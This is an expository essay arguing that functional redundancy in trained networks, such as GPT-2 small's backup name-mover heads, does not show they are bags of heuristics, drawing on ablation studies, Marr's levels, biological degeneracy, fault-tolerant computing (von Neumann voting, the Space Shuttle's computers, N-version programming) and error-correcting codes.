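# Whether functional redundancy is compatible with a single unified algorithm

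## The argument from redundancy and the terms it uses

A system is functionally redundant when more than one part can do a given job, so that losing one part has little effect. Trained neural networks are often redundant in this way. Some researchers take this as a sign that a network is a loose collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Others think it is equally consistent with a network that runs one procedure, since a system can contain several copies of the same procedure.

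A much-discussed case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, small units that move information from one word to another. Three of these, which the researchers called name mover heads, copy the right name into the output. When the researchers switched off all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads now did the copying.

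### The argument in premises

The inference from results like this one to a bag of heuristics runs as follows.

1. Researchers remove a part that contributed to an answer, and the network still gives the answer.
2. The answer survives because other parts of the network can do the same job.
3. Several parts that do one job must do it by different methods.
4. A network that does its jobs by many different methods is a bag of heuristics, meaning that its competence is the summed effect of many simple rules that it learned separately.
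5. Therefore trained networks are bags of heuristics and do not run a unified algorithm.

The reply rejects premise 3. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system, uses boats as an illustration. A boat with two engines of the same make can lose one and keep moving, and so can a boat with sails and oars, but only the second boat's means of propulsion work on different principles. An observer on the shore who sees only that the boat still moves cannot tell which kind it is.

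The argument bears on a larger dispute over whether theories of idealized agents apply to AI systems. Expected utility theory and related theories describe an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and has a procedure for choosing the action that does best by that ranking. If a trained network is a collection of separate rules, it may contain nothing that corresponds to the ranking or the procedure, and theorems about idealized agents would then describe it only by coincidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues address the same question in chess, asking whether networks learn algorithms such as search or only collections of simple heuristics. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice depends on those representations. These findings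 are direct evidence of the network's method, which redundancy does not provide. Rejecting premise 3 supports the theory of idealized agents much less, because a network could hold five copies of a routine for moving names around and still have no goals.

### Removing a part and replacing its state

Premises 1 and 2 rest on experiments inside transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both kinds of part read the stream and add their output back to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update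 as

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The 5% in the name experiment refers to the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

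Because the residual stream is a sum, two parts of a model can raise the same logit with no connection between them. Their contributions add up whether the parts follow the same rule or different ones, which is one reason the output alone is poor evidence of how the model produced it.

Ablating a part means removing its contribution, which can be done in several ways. Researchers can set the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, possibly for this reason, and instead used the part's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names. Averaging removes what varies between sentences (which name the head is moving) and keeps what is constant (that it is moving a name). McGrath and colleagues replaced the part's output with its output on another prompt, and repeated this with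 15 prompts because single substitutions varied so much.

An interchange intervention also inserts a state from another input, but the experimenter chooses that input to test a proposed algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The network processes the original text, then an altered text, and in the third run the experimenter inserts one stored state and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the algorithm is right, the output changes as predicted. For example, Wang and colleagues suspected that certain early heads signal where the repeated name first appeared in the sentence. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position was different, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from altering the later heads that pass the signal on.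 When the outputs came from sentences with other names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. So the heads carry the position and hardly any information about the name itself.

Researchers use many such tests to assemble a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on one task. The 26-head circuit for names reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues stress that what counts as the circuit depends on how researchers select connections and how they score the result.

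Ablation supports premise 2 less securely than it seems to. An ordinary ablation removes a part's signal in one step. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually reduced the signal from an important part and measured how parts downstream responded. A spare that switches on when the main part fails should stay flat until the signal falls to some level, and then rise. But in four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded linearly. Most of the 68 were what they call counterweights. In the clearest cases, a counterweight pushes against the answer in the intact model. This opposition shrinks in proportion to the reduction in the main signal, and a large enough reduction turns it into support. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also responded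 linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Some of what looks like a spare taking over may therefore be a counterweight's opposition weakening. Still, something in the network has to favour the right name once the main heads are gone, so the finding weakens premise 2 without overturning it.

### Copies, distinct heuristics and Marr's levels

If premise 2 holds and several parts can do the same job, those parts may be copies or distinct heuristics. Copies are parts that carry out the same procedure, possibly with different parameters (the numbers set during training). Distinct heuristics are parts that reach the same output by different rules, and each is reliable on only some inputs.

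Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, contains a clear example of a heuristic. One of its neurons responds when a player has just moved on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. It applies this rule only at that place on the board. It also fires wrongly when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The researchers who found the neuron guessed that the network tracks the board with many such rules, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them.

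Whether two parts carry out "the same procedure" depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in *Vision* (1982). The computational level specifies what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies the procedure and how its inputs and outputs are represented. The implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry out the procedure, or the numerical parts in a neural network. In Marr's example, a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying digits, may be following the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register, though the child uses neurons and the register uses transistors. A machine that looks up every sum in a stored table computes the same function as the cash register by a different algorithm.

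In these terms, functional redundancy is a fact about the computational level, because it means that two parts can produce the same result. Ablation shows which heads or neurons are involved, which is a fact about the implementation level. Premise 3 is a claim about the algorithmic level between them, and premises 1 and 2 establish nothing about that level.

The name circuit can be described at different levels. Wang and colleagues state its algorithm without mentioning any heads: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Two groups of heads help with the discarding. One group attends from the second "John" directly back to the first. The other attends to the word just after the first "John", where an earlier head has stored information about the preceding word. Both groups signal the position of the first "John". The circuit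 has one algorithm with a doubled part when described in three steps, but two methods of detecting a repeated name when described in finer detail, and the right level of detail is disputed.

### Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

Biologists met the same ambiguity earlier. In a 2001 review Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally separated redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, in which structurally different elements do. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives examples of each. Polyploid cells, which carry extra whole sets of chromosomes, are a case of redundancy. Cells can break down glucose by two pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, and either can stand in for the other if necessary, although their total effects on the cell's chemistry differ. That is degeneracy. (Learning theory uses the word for something else, directions in which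 a network's parameters can change without changing its loss, the measure of error that training reduces.)

Writers use the terms "redundancy" and "degeneracy" inconsistently. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, notes that some writers have called degeneracy "functional redundancy", which in its broad sense covers both copies and distinct heuristics. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, objects that researchers in its field still classify cases of degeneracy as redundancy because they have no formal framework for distinguishing the two. It also states that elements that are not identical must behave differently in some contexts, while identical elements cannot, a consequence of the distinction that matters for neural networks.

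Whitacre reports another observation by Edelman and Gally that gives premise 3 some support. Human planners keep components simple, assign each a single function, and add spares deliberately, whereas evolved systems have many components with several partly overlapping functions. Training resembles evolution more than planning, because no one assigns functions to the heads of a transformer, so one might expect degeneracy there too. But degeneracy is a matter of structure, and structural difference belongs to Marr's level of implementation. Two attention heads can have quite different parameters and both follow the rule "find the name that occurs once and copy it". A biologist could fairly call the pair degenerate, but the heads would still be copies because they run the same procedure.

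### The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis and its critics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 LessWrong post, states the view in premise 4 more fully. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. Heuristics include simple logical or arithmetical operations and lookups, such as a layer that responds to "Michael Jordan" by writing "professional basketball player" into the residual stream. Each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. By "all there is", the post means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. By "all you need", it means that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, could bring AI to human-level generality and beyond. The post presents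 this second claim with less confidence.

Under the hypothesis, networks can search or plan, but they would do so using heuristics. The evidence for it includes the Othello rules and, in a later revision, the finding that language models do arithmetic with neurons that each respond to a pattern, such as a range of answers. The author cautions that researchers can find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures, so the evidence will tend to make the hypothesis look better supported than it is.

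The post discusses redundancy only briefly, saying that spare name movers make sense if a network learns similar heuristics at the same time. This claim is weaker than premise 3, and in one respect it counts against that premise, because two similar heuristics learned together from the same data may well be copies of the same rule.

The author concedes the most serious objection, that any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is big enough. In that form the hypothesis rules nothing out, so the author relies on a further claim that could prove false, that people will be able to understand the resulting breakdown. One commenter replied that this does not follow from the definition, since a computer is nearly impossible to understand by inspecting its logic gates, even though each gate is easy to understand. The same commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis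 rule something out, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in the layers below. The author preferred to gather more evidence before committing to any such limit, and expected that the bag would at least be easier to read than the raw network.

Another commenter cited experiments with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, the most common kind online, as expected if it relied on familiar cases. It was also better at short shifts than at long ones, which looks more like a step-by-step procedure that accumulates errors. The author replied that small rules such as "a becomes b" and "b becomes c", combined with a limited ability to chain them, would produce the same pattern, and conceded that such a set of rules might meet the commenter's definition of an algorithm.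 If rules that chain together can count as an algorithm, then finding simple rules in a network does not show whether the network runs one, and premise 4 needs more defence than it usually gets.

### When redundancy counts as evidence

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Let $R$ be the observation that a network has functional redundancy, $H$ the hypothesis that the redundant parts are distinct heuristics, and $C$ the hypothesis that they are copies. By Bayes' rule,

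$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid C)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(C)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before anyone looked for redundancy, and the fraction before it is the factor by which observing redundancy should change them. If redundancy is equally probable under both hypotheses, that factor is one and the odds do not change.

A model that contains copies of the same circuit should clearly be redundant. Wang and colleagues use a toy case in which a model has two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does, so it still answers when one is removed. Distinct heuristics are a weaker reason to expect redundancy, because a rule that works on only some inputs can replace another only on inputs they both cover. A bag of heuristics with no overlap would have no redundancy.

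Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing overlapping heuristics with the wrong alternative, a single algorithm that exists in the network only once. Suppose, for illustration, that an ablated network keeps its answer with probability 0.9 if it contains overlapping heuristics, 0.9 if it contains copies of one algorithm, and 0.05 if it contains one unduplicated algorithm. Someone who considers only heuristics and the unduplicated algorithm, and starts at even odds, will be 95% confident in heuristics after seeing the answer survive ablation. Someone who starts by giving all three hypotheses an equal chance will end up at about 49% for heuristics, 49% for copies and 3% for the unduplicated algorithm. Redundancy makes the unduplicated algorithm unlikely but does not favor heuristics over copies.

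A defender of premise 3 can still argue that training rarely produces copies. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, though they find redundancy more likely when researchers examine only a narrow part of what a model does. However, *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) reports a 2022 result by Doimo and colleagues that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. These arguments concern the prior odds, $P(H)/P(C)$, and rest on what is known about training, not on whether an answer survives an ablation.

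Only inputs on which the parts behave differently can provide evidence that changes the odds. Exact copies always behave the same. Copies with slightly different parameters will differ a little on scattered inputs, whereas distinct heuristics should differ systematically on inputs that one rule covers and the other does not.

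## Identical copies and independently written programs in fault-tolerant computers

Engineers make computers redundant either by installing several copies of one design or by commissioning separate designs for the same job. Because they have the plans, they know which parts follow the same procedure, so they can check how much one can infer about a redundant system's methods from its failures.

### Majority voting among identical machines

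The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine out of undependable parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which he gave as lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. His parts are idealized switches that each give the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$ every time they operate. Errors accumulate in a long chain of these switches. If a memory cell passes its one stored bit through a switch on every cycle, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, the bit has only a 68% chance of being right after 100 cycles. Over many more cycles that probability approaches one half, and the cell no longer holds any information about the original bit.

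Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same input to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them give. Engineers call the version with three machines triple modular redundancy. Let each machine fail with probability $p$, independently of the others, and assume for now that the voter (the device that compares the outputs) never fails. The vote goes wrong if two machines fail or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two that fail, and each has probability $p^2(1-p)$. All three fail with probability $p^3$. So

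$$P_{\text{vote}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.1$ this comes to $0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028$, so a vote among three machines that each fail 10% of the time fails 2.8% of the time. The gain is larger for more reliable machines. At $p = 0.01$ the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. At $p = 0.5$ voting gives no gain, and above that it does worse than a single machine.

This calculation requires only that the machines fail independently, which identical machines can do. Triple modular redundancy is therefore a counterexample to premise 3 of the argument from redundancy, that several parts that do one job must do it differently.

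A real voter can fail too. Von Neumann built his from the same unreliable switches, which changes the formula to

$$P_{\text{vote}} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

If the voter errs 1% of the time, the 2.8% in the example becomes 3.7%. Adding more machines does not remove this limit, because the last switch before the output is always a single part. Von Neumann also studied voting repeated over many stages. He found that the overall error rate can settle at a low level if the voter's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is below one sixth (about 10% when $\varepsilon$ is 8%), but drifts to one half from any starting point if $\varepsilon$ is above one sixth.

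Von Neumann's general method of building a whole machine this way was impractical, because it roughly tripled the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about $2 \times 10^{76}$ parts. He therefore proposed a second scheme, multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of many lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each logical operation, a restoring stage takes the lines in threes and replaces each trio with its majority value, which moves the bundle back towards having all or none of its lines active. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that err 0.5% of the time, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors.

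Multiplexing also shows how easily copies lose their independence. Each majority value in the restoring stage goes out on three lines, so all three are either right or wrong together. If all three went into the next vote, it would compare a value with itself. Von Neumann's design shuffles the lines between stages to prevent this.

### Faults that every copy shares

Independence is a reasonable assumption for failures caused by wear, because a cracked joint in one machine does not affect the machine beside it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, point out that hardware designers had been able to treat wear as the main cause of failure and to assume that their components shared no design faults.

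A program does not wear out, so its wrong answers come from mistakes in how it was written, and every copy contains the same mistakes. Suppose three computers with no hardware faults run a program that is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the majority answer is used. All three give the same wrong answer on those inputs, so the failure rate is still 10%, and adding more copies would not lower it. If the three failed independently, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8% of inputs.

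An observer can check whether the parts fail on the same inputs. Exact copies in good working order do, but a part with a different design might not. The Space Shuttle's computer system was designed to make use of this difference.

### The Space Shuttle's five computers

The Shuttle's orbiter was unstable in flight, and its crew could not control it without computers. As Jenkins describes in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, NASA guarded against computer failure during ascent and re-entry by running the same software on four identical IBM machines in close synchronization. Each machine received its data by a separate route. If one disagreed with the rest, the majority prevailed and warning lights alerted the crew. No computer could switch off another, so the crew had to do that.

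The four computers guarded against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the software, because all four ran the same program, written by IBM. Testing could not rule out such a mistake, since by one estimate trying every possible branch of the 500,000 words of code would have taken 10,000 years. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* lists the possibility of an error common to all four computers and concern about the complexity of keeping them synchronized as reasons for adding a backup.

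The backup ran on a fifth computer. NASA hired a different company, Rockwell, to write the backup software from a separate set of requirements. Rockwell used a different development environment and none of IBM's code. Its program had only about 12,000 words of instructions, which made thorough testing practical. The two companies' programs were not completely independent, because both were written in HAL/S, a programming language designed for the Shuttle.

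The difference between the two programs mattered before the Shuttle had flown. On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup alongside the four primary computers. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, reports that the backup could not have started properly. A small programming error had let the primary set begin processing 40 milliseconds too early. All four were early together, so comparing them would not have exposed the error, but the backup could not synchronize with them. Engineers later estimated that the problem would have occurred on one launch in 67. According to Jenkins, no flight needed the backup to take over.

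The Shuttle therefore had both kinds of redundancy. It could survive the loss of one primary computer because the other three ran the same program, and it could survive the loss of all four because an independently written program was still available.

### N-version programming

N-version programming extends the idea behind the Shuttle's backup. Several programmers or teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. All $N$ programs run on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's inventors, based it on what he called a fundamental conjecture, that programmers working independently are unlikely to make mistakes that produce similar errors at the same point. By the mid-1980s engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

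In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the stronger assumption of statistical independence. They suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult problems even when they work alone. They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 geometrical conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out common mistakes.

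Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 (including those six) were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of cases.

To see how often several should fail at once, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same case is

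$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j),$$

that is, one minus the probability that none fails and the probability that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, puts the expected number at 127 cases in the million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. In 551 of these cases two programs failed, in 343 three did, and in two cases eight of the 27 failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

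In some pairs, the failures overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them too. The California program failed 936 times in total, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would be expected to fail together less than once in the million cases.

Knight and Leveson also examined the mistakes and found that four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code worked differently, but the first program failed every time the second did. In both cases, programmers shared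 a misunderstanding even though their programs otherwise followed different algorithms.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students objected. They called the student programmers' work a "casual programming process" and argued that a stricter process with better testing would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

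Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that they had followed the published definition of N-version programming and that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007. The rate in one of the UCLA experiments was 0.27, although they acknowledged that its test cases might have been chosen to be difficult. They also argued that counting identical faults does not answer the question, since a voter compares outputs and two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Many of the faults behind their own coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the program.

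Another objection, from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, was that a system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that the purpose of voting is to keep a service going despite faults, so a vote that produces no answer is also a failure. They added that if producing nothing counted as success, any program could be made reliable by making it always abort.

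Knight and Leveson also responded to the criticism that their programs lacked diversity by making the same criticism of their critics' UCLA programs. Their own specification was six pages long and left the choice of algorithms to the programmers. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so in their view the six designs were practically identical. If so, the UCLA programs were closer to copies than their six languages suggested. But no one had a precise measure of how different two programs are, so both this view and Knight and Leveson's belief that their own 27 programs differed greatly were informal judgments.

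The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. The UCLA team never published a statistical test of it. A NASA-led group then collected similar data from 20 programs, written under a process close to the one that the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent. Nobody had tested in a controlled comparison whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap in failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

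Separately written programs were still worth having. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about one eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been roughly 0.000001.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models, using five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Changing the programming language was of limited help. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs,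 though 40 showed no positive correlation.

Most of these failures came from the same mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. They should have computed the smallest circle that contains the points, which is smaller when the points form an obtuse triangle. In neural network terms, the separately written programs shared a heuristic that works on some inputs and fails on others.

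Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in the million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. The second figure overstates the benefit of voting, because in 10,296 of those groups at least two of the programs had never failed individually, so the vote could not have gone wrong.

### Why separately written programs fail together

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had already built a model on the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Take all the programs that a population of programmers might write for a specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them that fail on input $x$. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and because the two picks are independent, both fail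 with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, since $E[\theta]$ is the average failure rate of a single program. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is positive unless practically every input is equally hard. When difficulty does vary, two programmers working without contact will, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

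Suppose that 20% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on half of those, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 10% of all inputs. Two separately written programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 5% of all inputs. They would fail together on only 1% if their failures were independent across all inputs. Exact copies would fail together on 10%.

| Programs | Each fails | Two fail together | Two fail together, hard inputs only | Vote of three fails |
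|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, all inputs equally hard | 10% | 1% | no hard inputs | 2.8% |
| Separately written, 20% of inputs hard | 10% | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Exact copies, 20% of inputs hard | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Voting does not make the separately written programs in this example more reliable. The formula for triple modular redundancy applies to each input separately, and on a hard input every program is wrong with probability one half, so a majority vote is no more reliable than a single program. On inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, voting makes an error more likely. Von Neumann had recognized part of this problem when he remarked that his fixed error rate was unrealistic, because a part may be more likely to fail on some inputs than on others.

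The example also shows why a count of coincident failures is weak evidence about method. Pairs would also fail together on about 5% of inputs in a different collection where every input is equally hard, 44% of the pairs are exact copies, and the other pairs fail independently. An observer who knew only the overall failure rates, 10% for one program and 5% for two together, could not tell whether the collection contained copies or whether some inputs were harder than others.

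Looking only at the hard inputs separates the two explanations. Each separately written program fails on 50% of them, and two fail together on 25%, as expected if their failures are independent within that group. Exact copies fail together on 50%. Holding difficulty fixed therefore removes the excess joint failures for separately written programs, but not for copies.

Doing this with real programs is harder, because their inputs are not labelled by difficulty. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. They analysed ordinary tests and edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, separately. Programs failed together more often than expected by chance on both, and the excess was larger on the edge cases. Separating the tests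 this way is only a rough control for difficulty, since ordinary tests also vary in difficulty.

Their comparison between models is more useful. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that voting would bring if their failures were independent, while mixed groups achieved 44%. Both kinds of group faced the same problems, so the difficulty of the problems is unlikely to explain the gap. Programs from one model seem to have something else in common, though the figures do not show whether it is an algorithm or a tendency to make certain mistakes.

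### Programs built by different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input counts as hard whenever many programs fail on it. They may fail because the problem is intricate there, or because most programmers use the same flawed shortcut. If every program in a collection used the circle through three points, all the inputs on which that shortcut fails would count as extremely hard. Controlling for difficulty measured within that collection would then hide the shortcut the programs share.

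Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the failure rates on input $x$ for programs written by methods $A$ and $B$. For one program of each type,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

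A covariance has replaced the variance, and a covariance can be negative. If method $B$ in the earlier example also fails on half of a hard 20%, but a different 20%, an $A$ program and a $B$ program never fail together. If their hard inputs are the same ones, the figure is 5% again. Mixing methods can never do worse than the average of the two unmixed pairings, because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative and therefore

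$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right).$$

Programs drawn independently from a single population cannot, on average, fail together less often than chance. If programs of two types consistently do so, the two types must tend to fail on different inputs, which is good evidence that their methods differ. Failing together more often than chance is weaker evidence about methods, because it is compatible with exact copies, with different algorithms that contain the same misconception, and with unrelated programs given a hard problem.

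Similarly, two attention heads that make errors on the same sentences may follow the same rule, or the sentences may be so difficult that most rules would fail on them. The shared errors are evidence of a common rule only if the two heads share more errors than parts known to use different methods do on equally difficult sentences.

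## Error-correcting codes, whose parts differ but follow one scheme

An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can repair some damage to it. Its parts can each compute something different while all following from a single rule. This makes it different from both the Shuttle's four identical computers and its independently written backup.

### From repetition to parity checks

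The simplest code is repetition, in which the redundant parts are all copies. The sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, as in triple modular redundancy. If 111 arrives as 101, the receiver still reads a 1.

A parity bit can make up for the loss of any one bit of a message, although it is not a copy of any of them. The sender adds this bit to make the number of 1s even. The message 1011 has three 1s, so the added bit is 1 and the sender transmits 10111. If one bit flips on the way, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the receiver knows that there is an error but not where. If one bit is missing and the receiver knows which, the other four determine it. For example, 10?11 has three 1s, so the missing bit must be 1.

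Richard Hamming's code, published in 1950, can also locate an error. Its seven-bit version has message bits at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. Every position number is 1, 2, 4 or a sum of two or more of these (6 is 2 + 4), and each check covers the positions whose sum includes its own number. The sender sets the check bits so that each check covers an even number of 1s. The message 1011 becomes 0110011. If the sixth bit flips, the receiver gets 0110001.

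| Check | Positions it covers | Number of 1s there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | passes |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3 | fails |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | fails |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit. All three checks apply the same rule, but each covers a different set of positions, so someone who studied them separately could take them for unrelated rules. The scheme also uses only seven bits, whereas sending each of the four message bits three times would take 12, although repetition could then correct one error in each group of three.

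### A residue code step by step

A residue code stores a number as its remainders after division by several other numbers, called moduli. For example, a code with the moduli 3, 5, 7 and 11 might need to store only the numbers 0 to 14. It would store 8 as (2, 3, 1, 8), the remainders after dividing 8 by each modulus in turn.

The remainders modulo 3 and 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14, because no two numbers in that range share both. The remainders modulo 7 and 11 are redundant. Together the four remainders could distinguish 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1,155 numbers, but the code uses only 15, and this spare capacity makes correction possible.

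If the second remainder changes from 3 to 4, the code becomes (2, 4, 1, 8). We can find the fault by leaving out one modulus at a time and looking for the smallest number that fits the other three remainders.

| Modulus left out | Remainders that remain | Smallest number that fits | Between 0 and 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 (mod 5), 1 (mod 7), 8 (mod 11) | 239 | no |
| 5 | 2 (mod 3), 1 (mod 7), 8 (mod 11) | 8 | yes |
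| 7 | 2 (mod 3), 4 (mod 5), 8 (mod 11) | 74 | no |
| 11 | 2 (mod 3), 4 (mod 5), 1 (mod 7) | 29 | no |

For example, 74 is the first number in the sequence 8, 19, 30, 41, 52, 63, 74, all of which leave 8 after division by 11, that also leaves 2 after division by 3 and 4 after division by 5. Of the candidates, only 8 lies in the permitted range, so the modulo-5 remainder is the faulty one and the stored number is 8.

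The method corrects any single error. Two different numbers from 0 to 14 can share at most one remainder, because if they shared two, their difference would be a multiple of the two divisors' product, which is at least 15. After one error, any three of the remainders include at least two correct ones, so no wrong number in the range can fit all three. Two errors can make the method return a wrong number. If the third remainder also changes, from 1 to 0, leaving out the remainder for 11 gives 14 and the other three attempts give numbers outside the range, so the decoder returns 14.

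Any two of the four remainders identify the number, so a decoder that knows which units are missing can still recover it after losing any two. An ablation experiment would reveal this functional redundancy but would not show how the units are related.

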